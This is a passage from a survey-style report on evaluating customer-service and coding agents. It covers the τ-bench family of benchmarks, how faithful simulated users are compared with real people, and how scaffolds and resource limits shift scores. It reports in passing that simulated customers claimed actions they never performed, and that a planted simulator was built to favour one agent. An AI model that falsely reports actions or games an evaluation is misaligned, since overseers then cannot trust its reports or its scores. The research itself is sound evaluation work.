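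Running all 2,285 telecom tasks would be expensive, so Barres and colleagues selected 114, balanced by complaint and number of subtasks. Each has between two and nine subtasks. The complaints differ a good deal in how much work they need:

| Complaint | Tasks in the sample | Average actions to solve | Most actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2.3 | 8 |
| No mobile data | 36 | 4.3 | 8 |
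| Picture messages | 49 | 6.0 | 12 |

Picture-message problems, the hardest type of complaint, make up 43% of the telecom tasks. In the first tests, the success rates of GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Both models would have scored higher on a sample with fewer picture-message tasks, so their overall telecom scores partly reflect the mix of tasks the designers chose.

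On this sample, GPT-4.1 scored 34%, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 had scored 74% on the retail tasks and 56% on the airline tasks. Running every task in all three domains once cost about $40, roughly two fifths of which went to the simulated customer.

### τ³-bench: repairs, voice and a bank

On 18 March 2026, Barres and colleagues released τ³-bench for Sierra, which develops the benchmark family and sells customer-service agents. It corrects tasks in the three older domains, where users of the benchmark had found wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions. Many of the corrections came from an audit at Amazon, and Anthropic contributed several. There were more than 75 fixes, according to the separate evaluation harness EvalScope. Scores from before and after March 2026 are therefore based on slightly different tasks.

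The voice version keeps the tasks, tools and grader but replaces typed messages with a live call. The simulated customer may have an accent, call from a noisy café over a bad connection, and interrupt the agent. One misheard letter in a name or email address can stop the agent from identifying the customer, which it must do before it can do anything else in the task. At launch, the three companies' voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, and identification was the main bottleneck for all three.

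In the retail domain, the whole policy fits in the agent's prompt. For the banking domain, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules and product details over 698 documents, which the agent has to search during the conversation. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, and the agent has to find a tool's description before using it.

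In one of the 97 tasks, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the dispute has to be resolved first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

Tasks in this domain also need a single correct outcome, which is harder to ensure with so many products. Shi and colleagues therefore started with a structured table of products and their features, and had language models write the documents from it. If a task requires that only one savings account has a certain combination of interest rate and fees, a program can check this in the table. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks then checked each expected final state and the list of documents needed to reach it, and worked through at least one solution by hand. After the experiments, the team reread the trajectories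 to look for unintended shortcuts.

In one control, agents had no access to the documents and succeeded on only about 2% of tasks, mainly on two that test whether the agent refrains from inventing an answer. In a second control, the prompt contained exactly the right documents, and the best result was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The best agent that had to find the documents itself, GPT-5.2 with a command line for exploring the files, reached 25.5%. Agents given the right documents still failed most of the tasks, so finding them is only part of the difficulty.

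### Scores by December 2026

Sierra's May 2026 post *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% in the three older domains. The other recent figures come from several places. LLM Stats collects published telecom scores, while OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model providers, runs the airline tasks itself. Sierra tracks the voice agents, and the latest banking figure comes from Pinecone, which sells the search system that achieved it.

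| Domain | Early score | Later leading score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | above 80% (May 2026) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, November 2026) |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026) |
| Voice | 30% (OpenAI's gpt-realtime, August 2025) | 67% (xAI's Grok voice model, April 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 47.4% (Pinecone's Nexus, August 2026) |

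Telecom went from the hardest of the three original domains to the easiest in about a year, and it now hardly distinguishes the best models. OpenRouter now runs the airline tasks to check whether different providers serve the same model equally well, rather than to compare models' abilities. OpenRouter's top airline score, which comes from an older model, is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

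Models still score differently on the banking tasks, but small differences mean little. Pinecone reported that its own system scored one point higher than GPT-5.5, which led the public ranking with 46.4%. With 97 tasks, one point is about one task. GPT-5.5 had scored 37.4% in Sierra's May post, so something other than the choice of model, perhaps the search tools or the scaffold, seems to affect scores by more than Pinecone's lead.

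Results for a single model give a cleaner comparison between domains. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists the scores Aleph Alpha had published for its Kolibri-1 model by October 2026: 94.7% in telecom, 76.7% in airline, 69.9% in retail and 38.1% in banking.

### Building the agent instead of being it

In September 2026, Barres and colleagues released the newest benchmark in the family, τ^τ-bench (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"). In it, a coding agent has to build a customer-service agent instead of acting as one, and the agent it builds then serves simulated customers on tasks the builder has never seen. Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* explains the change by saying that whether a model can be a reliable service agent is "table stakes now", a claim that fits telecom better than banking.

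The designers broke each domain policy into single facts and scattered them through the kinds of records a business keeps, such as handbooks, call transcripts, spreadsheets and screenshots. In some tasks a simulated client holds facts that appear in no document, and the builder has to ask for them. The finished agent also has to stay within a budget for each conversation. If r̄ is its average reward, c̄ its average cost and b the budget, the builder's score is

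S = max(0, r̄ − max(0, c̄/b − 1)).

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 that spends 20% too much would therefore score 0.3.

Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, got the best result, 23.9%. Agents that one of the benchmark's authors built with a model reached 82.2%, but that author worked from the correct facts, so the figure is an upper reference point and not a typical engineer's score. Builders often stopped looking for information too early. On tasks with a client, builders that asked no questions averaged 0.16, and those that asked at least four averaged 0.50.

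The overall figure depends heavily on banking, which supplies 35 of the 53 tasks. Opus 5 scored 72.8% in retail, 55.9% in airline, 48.2% in telecom and 5.9% in banking. If the four domains counted equally, its average would be 45.7%.

The older domains have been public since 2024, so a builder could also remember a shop's rules instead of finding them in the records. The designers therefore changed every policy value in the retail and airline domains and updated the databases and reference answers to match. They left telecom and banking unchanged because they had seen far less evidence that models had memorized them.

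## How well simulated users stand in for people

The simulated customer in the τ-bench family controls when the agent learns each fact, whether the agent may change a record, and when the trial ends, even if it hasn't finished the task.

Barres and colleagues reproduce a retail conversation in which the simulated customer ended the trial too early. The agent asked the customer to confirm a change to an order, and the simulator sent its confirmation and the stop signal in the same message. The trial ended before the agent could call the tool to make the change, so the agent failed. In a real shop, an agent could still change the order after the customer had left the chat.

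Researchers judge simulators by their obedience and realism. A simulator is obedient if it follows its hidden instruction and the benchmark's general rules for customers, and realistic if an agent succeeds and fails with it as it would with people. These standards can conflict. People given the same instruction forget parts of it, misread it and answer in fragments, so a perfectly obedient simulator would not be realistic.

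### Obeying the script

τ²-bench's general rules require the simulated user to wait for the agent to ask before giving specific facts, invent nothing, use a tool only at the agent's request, and stop once it reaches its goal. To find out how often it broke these rules, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

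| Domain | Conversations | Any simulator error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |

The original table lists a critical error rate of 3 in 50 for telecom, which matches the 6% in the paper's introduction, but according to its caption telecom had none. Such errors limit what a benchmark can measure. Because they occurred in 13% of airline conversations, even a perfect agent would score only about 87%.

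Most of the simulated users' errors in the airline and retail tasks were harmless, such as breaking a rule about turn-taking. The critical ones came mainly from stopping too early or leaving out a condition. One simulated airline customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but told the agent to look for other flights instead.

Barres and colleagues attribute the simulator's lower error rates in telecom to the customer's tools. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulator can read the mock phone and report the result. A retail customer has nothing to look up, so the simulator has to answer from its written instruction or make something up. The tools also limit what the customer can do to the phone. In all eight telecom errors, the simulator signalled that it had been transferred to a human before the agent made the transfer.

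But the domains also differ in how complex their instructions are. Airline and retail instructions contain chains of conditions, such as dropping a second passenger only if the price exceeds $500, while a telecom customer mostly wants the phone to work. Barres and colleagues did not test retail customers with tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tools from that of simpler instructions. For critical errors, retail and telecom differ by only three conversations.

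Newer models also break the rules when they play the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) compared seven models in that role. Each model went through the same 375 airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks once, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instruction and the general rules into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, each tied to a quoted passage. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer.

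If c_ij is 1 when conversation i passes criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, a conversation with m criteria scores

f_i = c_i1 × c_i2 × … × c_im.

The average of f_i is the User Fidelity Score, the share of conversations in which the simulator broke none of its rules.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | User Fidelity Score | Simulator cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
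| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points when only the customer changed. In retail alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each task was run only once, so some of this variation could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce a range of about 30 points over 114 tasks.

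Jain and Sandhu sort the breaches into four families. The most common, with 480 failures, is premature disclosure. One telecom customer, for example, began by giving a name and phone number that the agent hadn't yet asked for. In breaches of groundedness, the simulator makes something up, as when one said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool. Goal deviation (134 failures) includes stopping early and accepting an outcome that the instruction forbids. The last family, missed information, covers customers who withhold a fact or skip an action that the agent requested.

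Goal deviation by the simulator lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points on average. Premature disclosure, the most common breach, lowered it by only 4, so the success rate hardly reflects it. Of the trials that the agent passed, 24.4% contained some kind of breach. In successful trials where the simulator disclosed too much, the agent made about one tool call fewer, so it got full credit even though the simulator had removed some of the work.

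All seven models scored lowest on fidelity in telecom, where Barres and colleagues had found the fewest errors. One reason for the difference may be that Barres and colleagues' list of telecom errors doesn't include premature disclosure. A tool can give a simulator the phone's true state, but it can't stop the simulator from revealing facts too early or claiming to have done something it hasn't.

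The fidelity scores are uncertain because one model both wrote and applied the criteria. Jain and Sandhu also checked the telecom tool calls without using a model as judge. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer had failed to take a required action, but 23 of those 54 had passed every criterion.

Designers can run such checks before choosing a simulator. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, measured the error rates of three candidate models with three agents, one of them deliberately weak. The team chose GLM-5.2 after checking that it made no fewer errors when the agent also ran on GLM-5.2. Fewer simulator errors would have given that agent an unfair advantage.

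### Behaving like a person

To test how realistic a simulated user is, researchers have to put people in the same role. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in nearly every group they compared. Each participant played the customer in four retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The team removed names and personality traits from the instructions given to both people and simulators.

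To select tasks of varying difficulty, the researchers ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They picked three tasks that the agent completed in none of the five runs, three that it completed in one, and so on up to five. This gave 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%.

With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of trials. The averages are close, but they hide larger differences that partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The team summarized these gaps as

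E = Σ w_i · |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of human trials at that level. For the American participants, E was 15.1 points.

Some of this gap probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. An agent may fail a task five times in a row through bad luck, and would then do better in new trials even with the same simulator. This could explain part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%. It can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because the average success rate on retail tasks was above 60%, so luck alone should have raised the rate.

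The differences between groups of people don't depend on that choice. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of trials with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

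The simulator represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately (E was 20.3 points) than speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). A benchmark that uses one default simulator gives a single success rate, so a developer could not tell from it that the agent served one group of customers less well.

Seshadri and colleagues also kept the agent fixed and compared four models as the simulated customer on all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

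*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study covering all 165 retail and airline tasks. The team had 451 people in the United States play the customer, with three people for each task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of trials with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, but less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users. The team attributes the lower rate to those models' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

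The transcripts suggest why simulators are easier to serve. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, and wasn't sure which order it was, so the conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in polite full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

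The team combined four measures of behaviour with agreement on task outcomes and on ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The ratings come from a survey after each conversation, in which models tended to find the agent more human-like than people did. (People also judged 70.6% of the trials that τ-bench counts as failures to be successful. They couldn't see the database, so some of them may have taken the agent's word for it.)

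Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator act more like a person by telling it to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users that behave more naturally may also fail to match human results more closely. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. They gave several models personas written by different methods and compared the outcomes. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the method that scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour missed the human success rate by 34 points, compared with 21 points when the model had no persona. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method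 reduced the error to 12 points with Gemini, but with a small Llama model it did worse than using no persona.

These human participants were also acting, so someone told to return an air purifier couldn't decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the start of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and used a second model to label how close the customer was to buying in the real and simulated messages.

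For customers who eventually paid, the real and simulated messages were almost the same. Among those who didn't pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did, because the simulated customers were more often still weighing the offer. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve this, because it then became too reluctant when playing customers who had paid. Sales differs from support, but τ-bench has the same gap because its simulated customer stops only when the goal is met, and so can't give up on a slow agent.

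### What the agent loses by working through a customer

Barres and colleagues also measured how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to work with a simulated customer. They ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks in three modes. In the default mode, the agent talks to the customer, who operates the phone. In no-user mode, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself. In oracle-plan mode, the agent again works with the customer but starts with the full list of tool calls that solve the task.

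GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower in the default mode, where the agent guides a customer through repairs, than in no-user mode, where it works alone. o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The agents could therefore carry out many repairs that they failed to guide a customer through. The gap was 30 to 40 points on tasks with few steps and under 20 on the longest tasks, because the agents often failed those even when working alone.

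This comparison isolates the total drop in performance from adding a customer. The agent has to draw out facts that the summary would have given it, explain each step, and wait for someone else to act. It also has to cope with the simulator's mistakes, which don't exist in no-user mode. The 18 and 25 points are therefore too high as estimates of how much the agents' communication skills fall short. Since no people took part, the drop with a real customer may also be different.

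An agent given the oracle plan no longer needs to diagnose the fault, so its gain over the default mode shows how much diagnosis was hurting its performance. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. The remaining failures come mostly from carrying out a known plan through another party.

Each telecom task also randomly assigns the agent one of three customers: a patient 41-year-old office administrator who is fairly comfortable with phones, a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and fears losing photos of her grandchildren, or a customer with no description. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. They did about as badly with the undescribed customer as with the librarian, or worse, so omitting the description does not make the customer neutral.

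Because each task has only one persona, these averages compare different tasks as well as different customers. Running every task with every persona would separate the two effects. Even then, the results would show how agents respond to a model playing each persona, not to real people who fit the description. Seshadri and colleagues tested how well such descriptions match real groups by giving the simulator a typical name and a home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The match with real participants improved by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and worsened by 8.6 points for Kenya.

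### Which conclusions simulation can support

The case for simulated customers is largely that they cost little and can repeat a task many times. GPT-4.1 played a τ²-bench customer for about six cents per conversation, and several of the models Jain and Sandhu tested cost under two cents. Seshadri and colleagues' human participants needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. Repeating each task many times, as Yao and colleagues do to test reliability, would be slow and expensive with people. Defenders can also argue that people are unreliable customers. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the 45 failed conversations they examined with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 with simulators.

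Simulators can make mistakes, since people do too, but their mistakes need to resemble people's if the score is to predict how an agent will do with people, and the evidence indicates that they don't. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulators and 24.5% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore put too much effort into the agent's tool calls and too little into helping confused customers. The 62.2% may overstate how often real customers cause failures, since participants could misread an instruction, while real customers usually know what they want.

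Repeatability is most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. If the simulator, its prompt and the tasks stay fixed, a clear improvement over many trials shows that the new version handles that simulator better. Changing the simulator moved the success rate by 9 points in one study and 15 in another, which is more than the gap between many competing agents. Scores obtained with different simulators therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking. The success rate is least reliable as a measure of how the agent would do with people, since most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than people did.

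Simulated users can change how agents rank if they make the work easier for some agents than for others, and current checks may not reveal this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users that worked with agents on web apps, games and other projects. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the faults. All three missed a simulator instructed to favour one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had also designed them.

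Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. One simulator behaved most like the original users, but a different one produced the ranking of agents closest to a reference ranking. A simulator's realism might therefore be an unreliable guide to how well it ranks agents.

Neither of the two large customer-service studies has tested whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people, because each gave its participants only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The benchmark's report should include whether the agents ranked in the same order both times.

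## How the executor's scaffold and limits affect scores

The same model can get quite different scores when only the software around it changes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with one scaffold and 57.8% with another, as Vats and Golev (2026) note in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6% on the same benchmark, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Time and memory limits matter too, so a score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a set of limits together. (Most research on this question calls the scaffold a "harness".)

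### What the scaffold decides

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides the scaffold's work into three procedures, which build the text that the model sees, carry out its action and decide when to stop. In slightly simplified notation, each step is

c_t = context(s_t),  a_t ~ π(· | c_t),  (o_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) ~ run(s_t, a_t),

and the loop repeats until stop(s_t) = 1. The state s_t includes the history and the remaining budget as well as the environment. The model supplies only π, the choice of an action given the text c_t.

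The action format can end a trial before the model's ability at the task comes into play. Liu and colleagues sorted all AgentBench trials by how they ended, averaged over the 27 models. Four of the eight environments show the range:

| How the trial ended | Operating system | Database | Card game | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 75.0% | 37.9% | 51.2% | 13.1% |
| Invalid format | 0.0% | 53.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
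| Invalid action | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 64.1% |
| Out of rounds, or repeating itself | 23.9% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| Conversation too long for the model | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

In the database set, the format check was strict and the model could not retry, so a single format error could fail a trial. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors mostly to poor instruction following. A scaffold that returned an error message and allowed another attempt might have prevented some of the failures, so the database score partly measures formatting.

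Yao and colleagues compared action formats in τ-bench's retail domain. With *function calling*, a model produces tool calls in a structured form its developer trained it to use. In the text formats, it writes the call as ordinary text, either alone or after a line of reasoning. The leading models of 2024 consistently did better with function calling, and text-based agents did better when they wrote the line of reasoning first. With function calling, GPT-3.5 made 2.08 calls per task that used nonexistent identifiers, compared with 6.34 when it wrote only the action as text. Llama 3 didn't support function calling, so its score of 14.8% came from a text format and isn't strictly comparable with the others.

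Function calling sometimes does worse than ordinary prompting, however. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a test in which models had to make several calls at once. They made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in function-calling modes, compared with 21 with ordinary prompting.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle long histories. AgentBench cut the history to about 3,500 tokens, but two older OpenAI models could read only 2,048. Only those two models had trials that ended because the conversation was too long. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a similar difference between current scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single shell tool and ends the trial when the history no longer fits. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and they shorten the history automatically.

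Even a small rule about retries can affect scores. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached the maximum reply length before it had finished. The OpenCode scaffold didn't let it continue, and the model scored 8 to 9 points lower with it than with the other two scaffolds.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

To find out whether failures come from the model or the scaffold, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran every combination of four models and four scaffolds on six benchmarks, with four trials of each task. One model couldn't process images, so it was tested on only four of the benchmarks. Together with some additional reference systems, these runs produced 52,168 trajectories.

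The table shows average success rates on SWE-bench-45, the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that people rated as taking at least an hour.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

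MiniMax scores almost twice as high as DeepSeek with OpenCode, but lower than DeepSeek with Codex CLI. The best scaffold depends on the model, because Codex CLI gives DeepSeek and Qwen their highest scores of the four scaffolds and MiniMax and Kimi their lowest.

The largest difference was on LOCA-Bench, whose tasks require an agent to keep track of a very long context. MiniMax scored 12.7% with Pi CLI and 87.0% with Codex CLI. On VitaBench, which has simulated customers as τ-bench does, changing the scaffold moved each model's score by only 4 to 11 points. Agents could use only the benchmark's own tools, which left the scaffolds less room to differ.

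Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each trial ended properly. Let S be the task score, from 0 to 1, and let U be 1 if the agent stopped normally and left something the grader could assess, and 0 otherwise. The average of U is the *valid completion rate*, and the average of U × S counts only the credit earned in valid trials. A low valid completion rate indicates problems such as crashes, timeouts or failed submissions, while low scores in valid trials suggest that the agent couldn't do the task.

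MiniMax with Codex CLI scored 36.4 out of 100 on AgentSkillOS, which requires agents to choose suitable skills and produce files. The score was low mainly because just under two-thirds of its trials did not produce a valid submission. The valid trials averaged about 95.

Kimi's results on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, are harder to explain. With Codex CLI, every trial was valid but the average score was 12.0. With OpenCode, 88% were valid and the average was 70.4, so the low score with Codex CLI can't be blamed on the model alone. Kimi's reasoning sometimes described a next step, but no action followed. This happened in 40.5% of trials with Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored about 12, but in only 6.75% with Codex CLI. Within each scaffold, the affected trials scored almost the same as the rest, so the missing actions can't account for the low scores.

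To find combinations that work unusually well or badly, the team calculated

Δ = v_mh − v_m − v_h + v,

where v_mh is the valid completion rate of model m in scaffold h, v_m and v_h are the averages for that model and that scaffold, and v is the overall average. Suppose a model averages 80%, a scaffold 70% and everything together 75%. The expected rate for the pair is then 80 + 70 − 75 = 75%, and an actual rate of 83% gives Δ = 8. Kimi with Pi CLI had a Δ of 8.7 points and MiniMax with OpenCode 7.9. Neither component alone is responsible for differences of this kind.

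### When changing the scaffold makes little difference

Liu and Han estimated smaller scaffold effects. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. These repeats matter because a model's score can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

On the same 45 hard tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and repeating a run changed the same share. Each of the three scaffolds came first with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied on the remaining model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. OpenCode was an exception in both directions. It trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hard tasks it beat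 mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

These findings are compatible with the large gaps in the table above. OpenCode is the only scaffold in both studies, and the one model they clearly share, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored about the same with it in both (24% and 22%). Liu and Han did not test MiniMax or Kimi, the models with the largest gaps, or the scaffolds DeepAgents and Codex CLI. Some large gaps may also come from how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

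Weaker models may depend more on their scaffold, a finding that *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) attributes to an earlier benchmark called Harness-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 fits this pattern, since its scores on the larger task set in Liu and Han's study stayed between 93% and 95% across scaffolds. Qwen3.6 doesn't fit it, because its scores varied much less than MiniMax's or Kimi's even though it was the weakest model on SWE-bench-45 when each had its best scaffold.

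### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Before 2025, few results could separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues chose nine benchmarks and nine models, and found that researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. The team then built an evaluation harness that runs trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its cost. They used it to run 21,730 trials in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000.

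The team compared a high reasoning setting with a low setting or none for four models. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract reports reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which may be an overstatement because the 21 can include ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result is weak evidence about later models that reason for much longer. However, Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped.

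The team also compared scaffolds designed for a specific benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. For τ-bench's airline tasks, the team had to discard the specialized scaffold because its prompt contained examples from the test.

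A scaffold's instructions can also contradict the benchmark's. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent is supposed to return an empty answer when it can't find the information, but the scaffold instructed it to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader treated as a wrong answer.

### Time, turns and tokens

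Limits on turns are common but hard to compare, partly because one scaffold's turn may contain more model calls than another's. τ-bench allows an agent 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. In AgentBench's knowledge-graph set, 67.9% of trials ran out of rounds or got stuck in repetition. Vats and Golev stopped two scaffolds after 40 turns, but the third, OpenCode, had no turn-limit setting and was limited only to 15 minutes.

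Time limits caused a dispute on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in September 2025. OpenBlock Labs had submitted an agent that appeared to rank first, but its run used a 30-minute limit for every task, while the correct limit for most tasks was five minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this raised the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks, left it unchanged for 2 and lowered it for 3. The organisers removed the score because "timeouts affect task difficulty", but said they believed the company had acted in good faith. A day later, the agent was back in first place with the correct limits, so it had not needed the extra time to rank first.

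With a time limit, scores also depend on how quickly the model's provider responds. An agent that would otherwise finish a task may run out of time when the provider's servers are busy.

### Memory and processing power

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model.

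The cause was the way Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. Container software uses two numbers: an amount that it guarantees and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model and scaffold with six settings, three of which show the pattern:

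| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

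On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points, probably because the tasks need less memory. Anthropic recommends specifying both numbers for every task and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups match. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic hadn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

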